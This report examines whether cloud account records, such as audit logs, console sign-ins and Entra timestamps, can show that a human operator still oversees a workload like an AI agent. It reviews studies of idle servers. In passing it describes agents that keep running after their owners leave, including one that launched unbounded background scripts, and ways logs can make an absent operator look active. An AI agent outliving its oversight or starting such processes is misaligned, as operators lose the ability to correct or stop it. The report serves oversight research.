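# Cloud account records as evidence that a human operator is still present

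## What a cloud provider can see of an account and its users

A cloud provider is a company that rents out computers, storage and software over the internet. The largest are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. A customer opens an account, puts a card on file, and can start a machine within minutes and leave it running for years. The provider records sign-in times, the last use of each password and key, the changes that people and programs make, and the customer's dealings with support and billing. Customers mostly use these records to investigate break-ins and satisfy auditors. The records may also help show whether anyone is still in charge of an account whose machines are busy.

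A *workload* is any program running in an account, such as a web service, a batch job or an AI agent. Its *operator* is the person or team who directs it and could stop it. A workload is *unattended* if no operator checks on it or can be reached about it.

### Agents that outlast their operators

People have left forgotten programs running for as long as there have been servers, but an AI agent, a program in which a language model plans and carries out actions over many steps, can do more than most of them. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a study of six agents that ran for two weeks in February 2026. Each agent ran day and night and had a named owner and its own virtual machine (a rented share of a physical server that works like a separate computer). By default, a timer prompted the agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist and act on anything that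 needed attention. The owners were present during the study, and the agents kept returning to them for instructions and rarely used the timers to advance their work, so agents of that date might well have stalled if left alone. The processes they started could still have kept running. When a researcher asked one agent to keep updating and checking a file, it launched two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete.

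An agent that loses its owner also loses the usual safeguards. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, point out that monitoring ends, so nobody notices when the agent's behaviour drifts, and correction ends, so the drift builds up. Logging, oversight and liability all presume a responsible person who can be found. Their paper is speculative design about agents on blockchains, where nobody can shut an agent down. A cloud provider can, but it first has to work out that no operator is there to do so. That may be hard, because *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that an AI with no identifiable owner could go on working normally for a long time, until it or the world around it changes.

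It is unclear how common this is. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes an agent as a one-time instruction that keeps running after the person has moved on. It cites a vendor's survey, which it calls rough, in which only one in five organisations had a process for retiring agents. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) reports on thousands of agents that the security firm Arrakis examined in its customers' systems. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days but still had working credentials. Some of these may have been on a quarterly schedule. The figure also doesn't measure how many active agents have no owner, and those are harder to detect and probably more dangerous.

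### The example account

Suppose a developer who works alone opens a cloud account, puts a card on file and starts two virtual machines, with an AI agent running on both. The agent calls the provider's services using an access key, a long-lived secret that the developer saved on the machines and that works without any sign-in. The developer also sets up a deployment job that reinstalls the agent's software every night from the latest version of the code, whether or not the code has changed.

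On day 0 the developer signs in, changes one setting, signs out, and then stops attending to the account, perhaps because of illness, a new job or boredom. The provider keeps charging the card, the agent keeps working, and the nightly job keeps running.

### The parts of an account

Even this small account has several parts. The *billing owner* is whoever the provider charges. Here that is the developer, but in a company it may be a finance department that never uses the machines. Google Cloud treats the billing account as a separate entity with its own audit logs, according to its *Cloud Audit Logs overview*.

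The provider can also see the account's identities. On AWS, every account has a root user with the account's own credentials, and the customer can add users with their own names and passwords. A *role* is a set of permissions without a password. A person or program that takes on a role receives temporary credentials. A *service account* is Google's term for an identity meant for software. On AWS, software can instead use a role attached to a machine, or an ordinary user entry whose key only a program holds. The agent in the example has a user entry of this kind.

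Virtual machines are resources the account pays for, but a program running on one can also make requests under whatever identity the customer has given it.

The provider records each request under a *principal*, the identity that the credentials belong to. AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* lists ten general types, including the root user, a user, a role session, another AWS account, an AWS service, and "Unknown" for cases that AWS cannot determine. None of the ten identifies the requester as human, since a user entry may belong to an employee or a script, and a role session may come from an engineer or a virtual machine.

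When a user takes on a role in AWS, the log entries for later requests show the role but not the user, unless the customer has configured AWS to require a "source identity" that carries over to those requests.

### Control plane and data plane

Providers divide requests into two kinds. Customers create, change and delete resources through a set of interfaces called the *control plane*, for example when they create a storage bucket, add a user or alter a network route. The *data plane* is the ordinary work that those resources do, such as writing a row to a database table.

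Default logs cover the control plane much more fully than the data plane. An *audit log* is the provider's record of who asked the control plane to do what, and when. AWS's version, CloudTrail, logs control-plane requests by default and calls them "management events". It logs data-plane requests only if the customer turns that on, at extra cost. Google Cloud's Admin Activity log records changes to resources, and customers cannot turn it off. Google also always writes a System Event log for changes made by its own systems, such as adding machines when traffic rises. Its Data Access log is off by default for every service except the BigQuery database, because such logs can grow very large.

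AWS and Google log requests to read settings differently, which matters for detecting an absent operator. AWS treats these requests as management events, so they leave entries. Google puts them in the Data Access log. An operator who opens Google's web interface every morning, checks that the machines look healthy and changes nothing may therefore leave no entry in the project's default audit logs and could look the same as an absent one, although a separate login log may still record the sign-in.

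Much of what a workload does appears in neither log, because calculations inside a virtual machine and its traffic to outside websites involve no requests to the provider's interfaces. The agent in the example could answer thousands of messages a day and add almost nothing to the audit log.

### Two requests and the entries they leave

To change a setting in the *console*, the provider's web interface, a person first signs in through a browser. AWS checks the password and any second factor, writes a sign-in entry and issues temporary credentials for the session. When the person clicks a button, the console sends a request using those credentials. The relevant service checks the permissions and makes the change, and CloudTrail writes a second entry.

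A program skips the sign-in page. It signs its request with a key or temporary credentials and sends it straight to the service, which checks the signature and permissions and replies. CloudTrail also logs this request.

AWS publishes sample log entries, including one in which a root user turns on multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) from a browser. In another, AWS's command-line tool reads a user's permissions. This tool sends requests that are typed at a terminal or written into a script.

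| What the entry contains | Change from a browser | Request from the command-line tool |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The account's root user | A session of a role |
| Time | 15 July 2023, 04:37:08 UTC | 9 September 2024, 17:51:44 UTC |
| Age of the session's credentials | 46 minutes | 88 seconds |
| Source address | 192.0.2.0 | 192.0.2.101 |
| Client software | Chrome 111 on Windows | Command-line tool 1.16.96 on Linux |
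| Read-only | No | Yes |
| Mark for a console session | Present | Absent |

The fields in the left column often indicate a person and those in the right column often indicate a machine, but each field has exceptions.

The client software field is the weakest evidence of a human operator, because somebody typing commands at a terminal would leave the same entry as a script that ran at that minute. In a sample from AWS's *CloudTrail log file examples*, a user starts two virtual machines by typing commands into CloudShell, a terminal inside the console. The entry lists the command-line tool as the client but is also marked as a console session. That mark is not fully reliable either, since it is missing from AWS's sample of a root user changing a password in Chrome.

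The source address can be more informative. For a request from a virtual machine, Google Cloud records the machine's external address if it has one. Otherwise it records the internal address, or a fixed label if the machine belongs to a different organisation. On AWS, the principal field can also identify the machine, because a role session that starts on a virtual machine normally has the machine's ID as its name. But the session's credentials can be used away from the machine. In a September 2025 incident that AWS reconstructed, an intruder stole such credentials from a web server, used them with the command-line tool, and six minutes later signed in to the console from a browser. The principal was the same machine's role throughout, even though the person at the browser was the intruder and not the operator.

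AWS marks an action as read-only if it changes no resource, but it marks console sign-ins as not read-only. It marks most requests to take on a role as read-only. Anyone who counts changes by filtering on this field will therefore also count sign-ins.

Cloud account records have no field that shows whether a human was paying attention. Apart from newer marks on some requests made through AI tools, nothing in the records distinguishes an agent from any other program. Inferring whether a person was involved requires reading several fields together, and often knowing how the customer set up the account.

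### How long customers can see the log

Every AWS account has an event history that nobody can edit. According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*, it holds management events from the past 90 days but no data-plane requests. A customer who wants a longer record must set one up, and events from before then can't be recovered once they are more than 90 days old.

According to Cado Security, a firm that investigates cloud break-ins, Google Cloud stores Admin Activity, System Event and login logs for 400 days, and customers cannot change that period. Binadox's *Mastering Log Retention in Google Cloud for Security and FinOps* gives the same figure for admin activity and a default of 30 days for most other logs, which customers can extend to as much as ten years.

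If the account in the example is on AWS, the developer's settings change on day 0 drops out of the event history after 90 days. On day 100, the history still contains entries from the nightly deployment job but none from the developer, so a reader could not tell whether the developer had left 100 days ago or three years ago. On Google Cloud, the same change would stay visible until day 400.

A search of the AWS event history also covers only one Region (a group of data centres in one part of the world) at a time. AWS records every root sign-in in its us-east-1 Region, wherever the customer's machines are. Somebody who searched only the Region where the agent runs could therefore miss the developer's sign-ins and conclude that nobody had signed in. Entries can also arrive late or incomplete. AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* describes a field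 that gives the reason. Reasons include heavy network traffic, a problem in CloudTrail and, in what AWS calls exceptionally rare cases, an outage at a service that sends its events to CloudTrail. A gap of a few hours is therefore poor evidence that the developer is absent, although late delivery is unlikely to explain a gap of three months.

### What providers keep for themselves

All of this comes from customer documentation, which describes what customers can see. Most of what providers keep and examine internally is undocumented.

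The providers' documentation gives a few hints in passing. When a request comes from inside AWS, the address field usually contains "AWS Internal" followed by a number, and AWS says only that the number is for internal purposes. Google offers logs of what its staff do when they access *customer content*, the data that a customer stores or processes. Its overview does not mention a similar log for *service data*, the sign-in times, usage figures and billing records that a provider generates or collects in running the service.

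A provider almost certainly holds more data about an account than it shows the customer. It has to measure how long each machine runs to bill by the hour, and it has to check the credentials on a request to a private database even if it doesn't log the request for the customer. Outsiders can only guess how long it stores the results and whether anyone checks them for signs of an absent operator. The 90- and 400-day limits apply to what the customer can see. The provider's own records may go back further, though privacy law and contracts restrict what it may do with them.

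## Why a busy workload does not show that anyone is in charge

A provider can measure how busy a machine is much more easily than it can find out whether anyone is looking after it. In the example account, the two virtual machines would look about as busy on day 100 as on day 0, because the agent doesn't need the developer to keep running. Most research on neglected machines was meant to help companies stop paying for useless ones, and much of it started from processor use. Processor use turned out to be a poor guide to whether a machine is useful, and it is probably a worse guide to whether anyone is supervising it.

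### Idle, unproductive, unattended and unowned

A machine is *idle* if it uses few resources, such as processor time, memory and network capacity. It is *unproductive* if it does nothing that anyone needs. It is unattended, as before, if no operator is watching it or within reach. It is *unowned* if no record names a person or team responsible for it.

A meter can show that a machine is idle. Whether the machine is unproductive depends on what people want from it, whether it is unattended depends on what its operator is doing, and whether it is unowned depends on whether anyone is recorded as its owner. The four conditions often occur together, but for every pair, some machines meet one condition and not the other.

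| Pair | Hard case |
|---|---|
| Idle and unproductive | A disaster-recovery server does almost nothing until the main system fails, but the business needs it. |
| Idle and unattended | An AI agent works day and night after its operator has left. |
| Idle and unowned | A deployment script creates a busy machine, and nobody records who is responsible for it. |
| Unproductive and unattended | An agent with no operator goes on answering customers' questions correctly. |
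| Unproductive and unowned | A server from a cancelled project is useless but still carries a current employee's name. |
| Unattended and unowned | The developer in the example has walked away from the account but is still its billing owner. |

*Identifying Resources for Cloud Garbage Collection* (Shen, Young and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes idle machines from unproductive ones with a grid of resource use against productivity. Some busy machines run important applications, and some quiet machines run nothing important. But disaster-recovery servers are productive while quiet, and many machines in large companies are unproductive while busy, because the company installs software on every machine for backups, virus scans, patches and compliance checks. This software can use a lot of processor time on a machine that nobody has needed for years.

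Ownership records can also be out of date. *Ownership at Large* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes how Facebook kept track of who was responsible for its software and data. It defines an owner as the set of people who take responsibility for something, which is unowned if the set is empty. Facebook had procedures to prevent that, so the harder question was whether the recorded owner was still the right one. Among roughly 100,000 scheduled data pipelines, Facebook recorded about 10,000 changes of owner in four months, partly because of a campaign to fix the records. Sometimes the best candidate for owner had already left the company.

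A machine can also have people looking after it and no owner on record. In *Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership*, Gilat, Engelberg and colleagues (2026) studied an organisation that didn't use the standard owner tags. Their system reconstructed ownership from work tickets, code history, audit logs and staff directories. It never counts a service account or a departed employee as an owner. If an automated pipeline created a machine, the system tries to trace that run to a code change or ticket, and then to the people named there. They tested it on 100 AWS resources against a general-purpose AI agent that knew nothing about the organisation. They pooled the owners that either system found and the records supported, giving more weight to those with closer ties to a resource. By that measure, their system found 92% of the owners and the general-purpose agent found 55%.

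A cloud provider would struggle to copy this, since it doesn't normally hold its customers' tickets and code history. Records that link a person to a machine also mostly show past work. An engineer who built a machine two years ago and still works at the company would count as an owner, even if they haven't looked at it since.

### How much of a data centre is idle

The best-known figure is that about 30% of servers do nothing useful. It comes from a study of about 4,000 physical servers at five sites in 2014. Anthesis, the consultancy behind the study, estimated that there were 10 million such servers worldwide. The US government's Energy Star programme still cites the 30% figure in *Identify and Remove Unused Servers*, but warns that estimates vary.

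*Zombie/Comatose Servers Redux* (Koomey and Taylor, 2017), a follow-up with about four times as many servers, classed a server as "comatose" if it showed no network, user, connection, memory or processor activity for six months. It found that 25% of physical servers in the old and new samples combined were comatose, as were about 30% of virtual machines in the newer data.

The study describes comatose servers as delivering no useful services, but it measured activity rather than usefulness. A server counted as active if it showed signs of activity in at least 5% of 15-minute intervals. That is equivalent to 72 minutes a day, so a forgotten server with a long enough nightly backup and virus scan could pass as active. It is also unclear how long the observation lasted, because the study gives its six-month period as 5,760 intervals of 15 minutes, which is only 60 days.

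At the sites measured in both years, the share of comatose servers fell from 34% to 8% after managers saw the figures. Those companies evidently still had people who could switch the machines off. Nobody had been checking on many of these servers, but most were probably not unattended, because someone could still be reached.

Later estimates of how many machines are idle differ widely, mainly because each team defined idleness differently. Yang, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing IT FinOps and Sustainability through Unsupervised Workload Characterization*, used data from thousands of virtual machines at a large organisation. Their software sorted periods of each machine's operation into four groups by processor, memory, network and disk use, and they labelled the quietest group "inactive". They counted a machine as non-productive if it stayed in that group for seven days. By this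 test 35.6% of the machines were non-productive, while fixed thresholds like those cloud providers use caught only 1.1%. One AWS threshold, for example, counts a machine as idle if over seven days it averages below 2% of its processor capacity and below 5 megabytes of network traffic.

Yang and colleagues had no independent list of which machines people really needed. They considered 35.6% reasonable because earlier studies had found more than 30% of servers comatose. This is weak support, since those studies looked for six months without activity and theirs looked for one quiet week. Yang and colleagues also treat all idle machines as non-productive, but the disaster-recovery server is productive even while idle.

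The owners' reactions are more informative. The team asked about 41 of the machines it had flagged. The owners began to shut down 9 and resize 4, and they said that 18 were necessary, although they were considering merging the work of 14 of those with other machines. The other 10 have no reported decision. Owners therefore described 58% of the 31 machines with a reported decision as necessary. The sample is small, but it suggests that many of the machines in the 35.6% were needed even though they were idle.

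A stricter cut-off gave a much lower figure in a managed cloud, where a company runs machines for many business customers. In *A Semi-supervised Learning Based Method for Identifying Idle Virtual Machines*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2023) checked nearly 3,000 machines at the Chinese firm Sangfor and followed up on 133, or about 4%, that their model rated more than 95% likely to be idle. The reported percentages work out to 83 machines that staff shrank, 3 they shut down, 9 they reclaimed, 16 they left alone and 22 that nobody confirmed either way. Some of the 16 were new or held spare capacity for sudden demand. The team had trained the model on machines that IT staff labelled using only past resource use, and the team acknowledges that such labels don't really reflect whether anyone was using the machine.

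None of these cut-offs would reliably classify an AI agent's machine as busy. If an agent sends its prompts to a language model on another company's servers, its own machine spends most of its time waiting for replies. Such an agent could send hundreds of emails a day while using very little processor time.

### Tracing a machine back to its users

Pleco, the tool that Shen and colleagues built at IBM, classifies machines by who or what depends on them. They took the idea from garbage collection, in which many programming languages free up memory by deleting any object that no active part of the program refers to. Pleco draws a graph whose links represent dependencies, such as a web server that needs a database. One artificial starting point, the root, stands for all human users and all applications outside the study. Pleco classes a machine as unproductive if no chain of links connects it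 to the root.

The method has four steps.

1. A collector on each machine gathers logins, terminal activity, network traces, application logs and configuration files. Pleco adds data from cloud services such as load balancers.
2. Pleco gives each link a score from 0 (inactive) to 3 (almost certainly active). A user's terminal connection from yesterday scores high, and one that has sat idle for over a week scores lower.
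3. It deletes links in order of score. Machines that lose their connection to the root when the 0s go are unproductive with high confidence. Those that drop off when the 1s go are medium confidence, and those that drop off with the 2s are low confidence.
4. A separate model, trained on resource use, then checks the machines that Pleco has flagged. If that model is more than 80% sure, it moves Pleco's confidence up or down by one level.

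Shen and colleagues tested Pleco on 51 machines belonging to eight owners in IBM Research's private cloud. The owners eventually agreed that 18 were unproductive. Pleco flagged 25, including all 18, so 7 of its 25 flags (28%) were wrong. It was right about 6 of the 7 machines it flagged with high confidence and 12 of the 18 it flagged with medium confidence.

The owners initially labelled 8 of the 18 unproductive machines as productive, and only one productive machine as unproductive. They corrected themselves over several rounds, after Pleco had shown them what was running, so the final labels are not fully independent of the tool under test. The result also matters for judging whether an operator is present, because even owners who were employed, reachable and willing to answer questions didn't know what some of their machines were doing.

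Pleco could not find an unattended agent, because its root combines the people who use a machine with the people who run it. Suppose members of the public send messages to the agent in the example. Each message links the agent's machine to the root. After day 0 the developer's link weakens and eventually disappears, but the users' links stay strong, so Pleco would class the machine as productive. That would be correct, since people want the agent's answers. Detecting an absent operator would require a different graph, in which the root contains only people who could stop the workload and the links represent control.

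A related tool for AWS, *Garbo*, by natict, starts instead from a list of core resources that somebody writes by hand. It reports resources that appear unused and deletes nothing. People use the list to record directly what they need, but it can easily remain in use after the person who wrote it is gone. If the developer had listed the agent's machines on day 0, Garbo would count them as used until somebody edited the file.

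### When login history helps

The study most relevant to human presence is Kim, Zeng and colleagues' *iCSI* (2017), which used login history among other evidence. The team, from IBM and the University of Virginia, collected data every four hours for four weeks from 750 virtual machines in IBM's private data centres. The logins were to the machines themselves, for example over a remote terminal, not to a cloud provider's console.

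iCSI first removes the obvious cases. It classes a machine as inactive straight away if all of the following hold:

- nobody has rebooted it in six months;
- it runs no significant processes, meaning programs that users care about and not system maintenance;
- nobody has logged in for three months;
- it had no connections to outside applications or other machines during the data collection.

Three months without a login is never enough by itself to classify a machine as inactive. Even together, the four rules identified only 5–7% of the inactive machines in a sample of 70. They would not flag the agent's machines in the example, however long the developer stayed away, because the agent is a significant process and has outside connections.

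For the remaining machines, what counts as evidence depends on what the machine is for. *A Supervised Learning Model for Identifying Inactive VMs* (2016), an earlier paper by the same team, compared 27 measurements from the same 70 machines, including logins, processor use and connections, with the users' own statements about which machines were active. No measurement had a correlation as high as 0.5. The users then explained that a machine for data analysis uses its processor heavily, while a developer's machine does little processing but people log in to it often during the day. When the team sorted the machines by purpose, the correlations rose sharply. For development machines, the correlation was 0.85 for the number of logins and 0.91 for daytime login hours. These figures may be somewhat inflated because the 70 machines were split among five purposes, or about 14 each.

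| Purpose of the machine | Does iCSI use login history? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Yes | Logins, daytime hours, remote connections, programming activity |
| Other or unclear | Yes | Daytime logins, maintenance commands |
| Data analysis | No | Processor and memory use, open ports, connections |
| DevOps (building and running software) | No | Significant processes and their resource use, connections |
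| Storage and backup | No | Storage processes, network traffic, memory use, connections |

An AI agent's machine is probably more like the data analysis and DevOps machines than a developer's workbench. The team did not find login history informative enough to use on those machines, which suggests that long gaps between logins may be normal there even when the operator is present.

iCSI then runs a classifier for each purpose that a machine might have and combines the results. Finally, it changes a machine from inactive to active if the machine is connected to an active one. This last step reduced the number of active machines that iCSI missed from 69 to 47.

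Kim and colleagues measured iCSI's accuracy by asking the machines' users which ones were active. iCSI recognised 90% of the active machines (a recall of 0.90), and 81% of the machines it called active really were (a precision of 0.81). Anyone planning to switch off the inactive machines also needs to know how often an "inactive" flag is wrong, which has to be calculated separately.

The paper lists 750 machines, 472 active and 278 inactive. iCSI missed 47 of the active machines, so it correctly identified 425, which matches the recall (425 ÷ 472 ≈ 0.90). If those 425 were 81% of the machines it classified as active, it classified about 525 as active (425 ÷ 0.81) and about 225 as inactive, including the 47 that were in use.

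| | iCSI called it active | iCSI called it inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use | 425 | 47 | 472 |
| Not in use | 100 | 178 | 278 |
| Total | 525 | 225 | 750 |

So 47 ÷ 225, or about 21%, of the machines iCSI flagged as inactive were in use. The paper could also mean that 472 and 278 are the numbers iCSI flagged. The error rate would then be 47 ÷ 278, or 17%, but the recall would be 0.89, which fits slightly less well. Either way, roughly one flag in five was wrong, even though iCSI had data on the processes, logins and connections inside every machine. The true rate may be a little lower, because the users, like the owners in the Pleco test, may have claimed to need machines they had forgotten about.

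Pleco and Garbo did worse on the same machines. Pleco had a recall of 0.75 and a precision of 0.69, and Garbo had 0.70 and 0.67. In its own trial, Pleco had identified 26 of 33 productive machines (79%) and had not classified any useless machine as productive. Kim and colleagues attribute the weaker results to machines that work alone. About 30% of the active machines had no outside connections, so a method based on links has little data for classifying them.

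### Why these studies would miss an absent operator

All of these tools look for machines that a company could switch off. By that standard, the company should leave a busy, useful machine alone. Yang and colleagues say they expect nobody to take any action on machines that are constantly active. An agent that does valuable work with no operator would fall into that group.

The way the teams chose and labelled machines also probably left their samples with a smaller share of unattended machines than the data centres they came from. In the Pleco trial, owners installed the data collector and then labelled the machines. For iCSI, users supplied the labels, and the 750 machines had about 200 owners between them. A machine whose operator had vanished would have had nobody to install the collector or answer the survey.

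The closest evidence of an absent operator in these studies is the lack of a reply about some flagged machines. At Sangfor, nobody confirmed what to do with 22 of the 133 flagged machines, which Yu and colleagues attributed to unspecified problems with users. The 10 machines in Yang and colleagues' feedback may have been undecided only because a busy team had not yet replied. All of these machines had also looked idle. Google Cloud has a detector for busy projects without active owners, but none of these studies tested anything like it, so they give no estimate of how common such projects are.

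Most of the data also comes from private clouds, where the company that owns the machines employs their users. The company can install a collector on every machine, look up who has left and ask a manager about the rest. A public provider usually has only a customer's contact details and its own records. Kim and colleagues note that privacy concerns would generally rule out their kind of data collection there.

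### Asking for a sign of life

Some organisations have stopped inferring neglect from activity and instead ask owners whether they still need their machines. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, gives its staff and visiting scientists small personal allowances of virtual machines, which they often forget to delete (CERN, 2018). Each machine has an expiry date, on the same terms whether it is idle or at full load, and CERN emails the owner several times before that date. A renewal lasts 180 days, according to CERN's *VM Expiration*. If the owner doesn't renew, CERN locks the machine and shuts it down, then deletes it a week later.

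This is much closer to a test of whether the machine is unattended, but it isn't perfect. Some users set the expiry date far in the future or deleted it, so CERN's system looks for such changes and restores a reasonable date. Users can also renew from the command line, so a script, or an AI agent with the right permissions, could presumably renew for them.

What people are asked also matters. Wikimedia, which hosts Wikipedia, offers volunteers free virtual machines and asks them to claim the projects they still use. In its 2020 call, which at one point had 79 projects unclaimed, anyone who used a project could mark it as in use and keep it for another year, even if they weren't one of its administrators. Such a claim shows that somebody wants the project, which is evidence that it is productive, but that person may not know who runs it or how to stop it. By 2024, Wikimedia also cited preventing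 hijacking as a reason for the exercise.

Asking who is responsible for a server is more useful than checking how busy it is. The Eclipse Foundation, which supports open-source software, told projects using one of its servers to name the person responsible for managing it and to keep to a schedule of updates. One project, Paho, had not replied by the deadline in March 2025. In *Paho Vserver shutdown* (2025), the Foundation gave the project until 3 July to respond. Otherwise it would shut the server down and delete it after a further 60 days, however busy the server was.

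## Console sign-ins and what counts as a person logging in

Unlike users at CERN and the Eclipse Foundation, few cloud customers have to renew their machines or name a responsible person. For most accounts, the closest substitute is a sign-in to the provider's console. This is better evidence of a human operator than processor use, because people often need the console and programs seldom do. But providers define a sign-in differently, and some operators rarely use the console, while some programs do sign in to it.

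### What each provider records

AWS writes an entry called ConsoleLogin for each attempt to sign in to its console, including failed ones. The entry records the user, time, IP address, browser, result and whether the user supplied a second factor. Counting entries without checking the result will count failed attempts as sign-ins. An ordinary user's sign-in, unlike the root user's, may be recorded in any of several Regions, depending on the sign-in URL, a browser cookie and sometimes the user's location.

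Azure customers sign in through Microsoft Entra ID, a directory service that also controls access to Microsoft's email and office software. An Entra sign-in is a request to that directory by a user or by software acting for one, and it may have nothing to do with Azure. An engineer who reads company email every morning could have recent Entra sign-ins without having opened the Azure console for a year. Individual log entries show which application was used, but the summary dates that Entra stores for each user do not.

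Google's log also covers a person's whole Google account. According to Google's *Login Audit Activity Events*, a successful login produces an event that gives the type of credential and each challenge the user faced, such as a password or a security key. Google's *User log events* explains that Google merges attempts made close together, so five wrong passwords followed by the right one may leave only two entries. The log leaves out logins from email programs and other software outside the browser, unless Google considers them suspicious. The log is for administrators of organisations, so a lone developer with a personal Gmail address would not have access to one.

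Many companies run their own central login service, called an *identity provider*, which confirms employees' identities to outside services. The cloud provider records different information depending on whether a person signs in through the identity provider or directly to the cloud provider.

| Route | AWS | Microsoft Entra | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly, with the provider's own credentials | ConsoleLogin under the user's name | Interactive sign-in | Login of type "Google Password" |
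| Through a company's identity provider | ConsoleLogin under a role, with a session name that may identify the person | Interactive sign-in | Login of type "SAML" or "OIDC", two standards for single sign-on |
| As the root user | ConsoleLogin under "Root" | No root user; an administrator leaves an ordinary user's entry | No root user; an administrator leaves an ordinary user's entry |

AWS's records show the least about users who sign in by the second route. AWS always records that they used no second factor, even if the company required one, because the company did the checking. IAM Identity Center, AWS's newer sign-in service, has the same limit. According to AWS's *Understanding IAM Identity Center sign-in events*, a successful sign-in with a password held in Identity Center leaves three or five entries, which record each request for a credential, the result of each check and the final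 success. If an outside identity provider does the checking, AWS runs no second-factor step and records the final success. The company then has better evidence than AWS that a person was there.

Google's log can also mislead. When an employee uses an older form of single sign-on from an unfamiliar device, Google may record a failed password login just before the successful one, even though the employee didn't mistype anything.

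### Interactive and non-interactive sign-ins

Entra separates sign-ins by whether the user supplies an authentication factor, such as a password, a code sent by text message or a fingerprint. Microsoft calls a sign-in *interactive* if the user supplies one and *non-interactive* if an application or part of the operating system signs in on the user's behalf.

Most non-interactive sign-ins come from tokens. When someone signs in to an application, Entra issues it a short-lived access token and often a longer-lived refresh token. Before the access token expires, the application sends the refresh token to Entra and gets a new access token. Entra records this as a non-interactive sign-in by the user. An application that renews its access token every hour would produce 2,160 sign-ins under that user's name in 90 days, even if the person left on the first day.

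The IP address in these entries doesn't always help either. Microsoft notes that if the application runs on a server and holds its own secret, the entry shows the address where the original token was issued, not that of the machine that renewed it. An absent developer's home IP address could therefore keep appearing in the log for months.

A non-interactive sign-in can still involve a person. Someone who opens an application on a company laptop may get in through single sign-on without typing anything, and Entra counts that as non-interactive. An employee could therefore work at a computer every day without the date of their last interactive sign-in changing.

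Microsoft used to record some non-interactive sign-ins made with FIDO2, the standard behind security keys and passkeys, in the interactive log, with browser details. Since 11 April 2025, it has put all new sign-ins that obtain a refresh token with a FIDO2 key in the non-interactive log. If a user's interactive sign-ins stop in April 2025, the logging change may be the cause rather than the user's departure.

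### Entra's three timestamps

Entra also stores three dates for each user, defined in Microsoft's *signInActivity resource type*. It keeps these dates as long as the user's entry exists, so they can outlast the individual log entries.

| Timestamp | Sign-ins it covers | Counts failed attempts? | Data begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last sign-in | Interactive | Yes | April 2020 |
| Last non-interactive sign-in | Non-interactive | Yes | May 2020 |
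| Last successful sign-in | Both kinds | No | 1 December 2023 |

The most useful fact for someone looking for an operator would be the date of that person's last successful interactive sign-in, but none of the three gives it.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Captures Timestamp for Last Successful Sign In for User Accounts* shows the problem with a real account on 15 December 2023. The last interactive attempt was at 14:46. The last non-interactive sign-in and the last successful sign-in were both at 19:08 and had the same request ID, so the latest success was a sign-in by software. The person may have signed in successfully at 14:46 or may have failed the second-factor check. Either would have updated the interactive timestamp.

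One reader of that article wanted to know when someone had last successfully signed in with a username and password. Another suggested using the interactive timestamp whenever the latest successful sign-in was non-interactive, but that timestamp can be the date of a failed attempt. It is safer to look up the interactive attempt by its request ID in the sign-in log, if the log still goes back that far.

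The difference matters most for an abandoned account, because strangers may try its password. Suppose the developer in the example had been an Entra user, and somebody entered a wrong password on day 80. The last interactive sign-in date would move from day 0 to day 80, and a report based on it would class the developer as recently active.

An empty field is also ambiguous because Microsoft did not fill in the last successful sign-in for earlier dates. The field may be blank for someone who last signed in successfully in 2022 or for someone who never did.

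### Microsoft's 90 to 180 days

Microsoft's *How to detect and investigate inactive user accounts* suggests that 90 to 180 days without a sign-in is a reasonable window for identifying inactive accounts in many organisations. It advises administrators to consider every legitimate reason for not signing in, such as holidays. Once they find an inactive user, it advises them to check whether that person still works there and still needs access, and whether anyone needs the account for another reason.

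Microsoft gives no data to support the range, which it wrote for company administrators looking for the accounts of people who have left. An administrator can check with HR before removing an account, but a cloud provider that sees no sign-ins from a customer for 90 days has nobody comparable to ask. How long people go without signing in also may not match how often a workload needs attention. A stable web service might need no console visit for a year, while an AI agent could do a lot of damage in its first unsupervised week.

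### Operators who don't open the console

Many engineers prefer the command line. The developer in the example could manage both virtual machines from a laptop with a saved access key without creating a ConsoleLogin entry.

That may become less common on AWS. In November 2025, AWS (2025) introduced a command, `aws login`, that opens a browser, lets the developer sign in as they would to the console, and then gives the command-line tools temporary credentials. According to AWS's *Login credentials provider*, these credentials last 15 minutes and renew themselves for up to 12 hours, after which the developer has to log in again. Somebody who works this way every day would sign in through the browser about once a day, so a long gap in sign-ins would be stronger evidence that they had gone than it is for a colleague with a saved key. But AWS still supports access keys, and existing customers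 don't have to switch.

Other operators work through a deployment pipeline, a system that installs new software whenever someone approves a change to the code. These operators may review changes every day in a code repository hosted by another company, but the cloud provider sees only the pipeline's identity, which authenticates without a console sign-in.

Some companies resell a provider's cloud services and have their own websites for managing them. A customer who uses such a website signs in to the reseller, whose software then makes the requests to the provider. Something similar can happen when one AWS account manages another. If a user in the first account takes on a role in the second, AWS shows the second account the caller's account number and an internal ID, but no user name. Any console sign-in is in the first account's log.

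Google's summary dates can also miss people who sign in every day. Ian Crew, who works in IT at the University of California, Berkeley, asked Google's support staff what updates a user's "last login" date and posted the reply in *What causes "last login time" to be updated?* (Crew, 2025). According to the reply, one version of the date changes only after a login on Google's own pages or a suspicious login by software. It doesn't change after a login through single sign-on, which Berkeley required of everyone. A second version includes single sign-on, but neither changes when someone uses a phone app. An administrator who picked the first version for a university like Berkeley could mark most of the staff as inactive.

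### Sign-ins without the operator

Token renewal is the most common way for an absent person to appear active, but Entra at least labels it. A colleague's sign-in is harder to distinguish. If two people share the root user's password, a finance officer who signs in to download an invoice leaves the same kind of entry as the engineer who built the system. The entry shows that someone has access, but not that they know what the agent does or how to stop it.

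Intruders can produce successful sign-ins as well as failed ones, and they may not need to sign in at all. After someone signs in, the browser holds a *session token* so that they don't have to prove their identity on every page. Malicious software on their computer can steal this token. Okta, which sells login services, counted such tokens in a batch of stolen data that appeared on the messaging service Telegram on 2 August 2026. Those that had not expired included 9,213 of 9,829 for Google, 1,763 of 2,491 for Microsoft, and 254 of 349 for Amazon, although the Amazon tokens include shoppers' accounts. An intruder with a working token could make changes in the console under the absent developer's name without a new sign-in.

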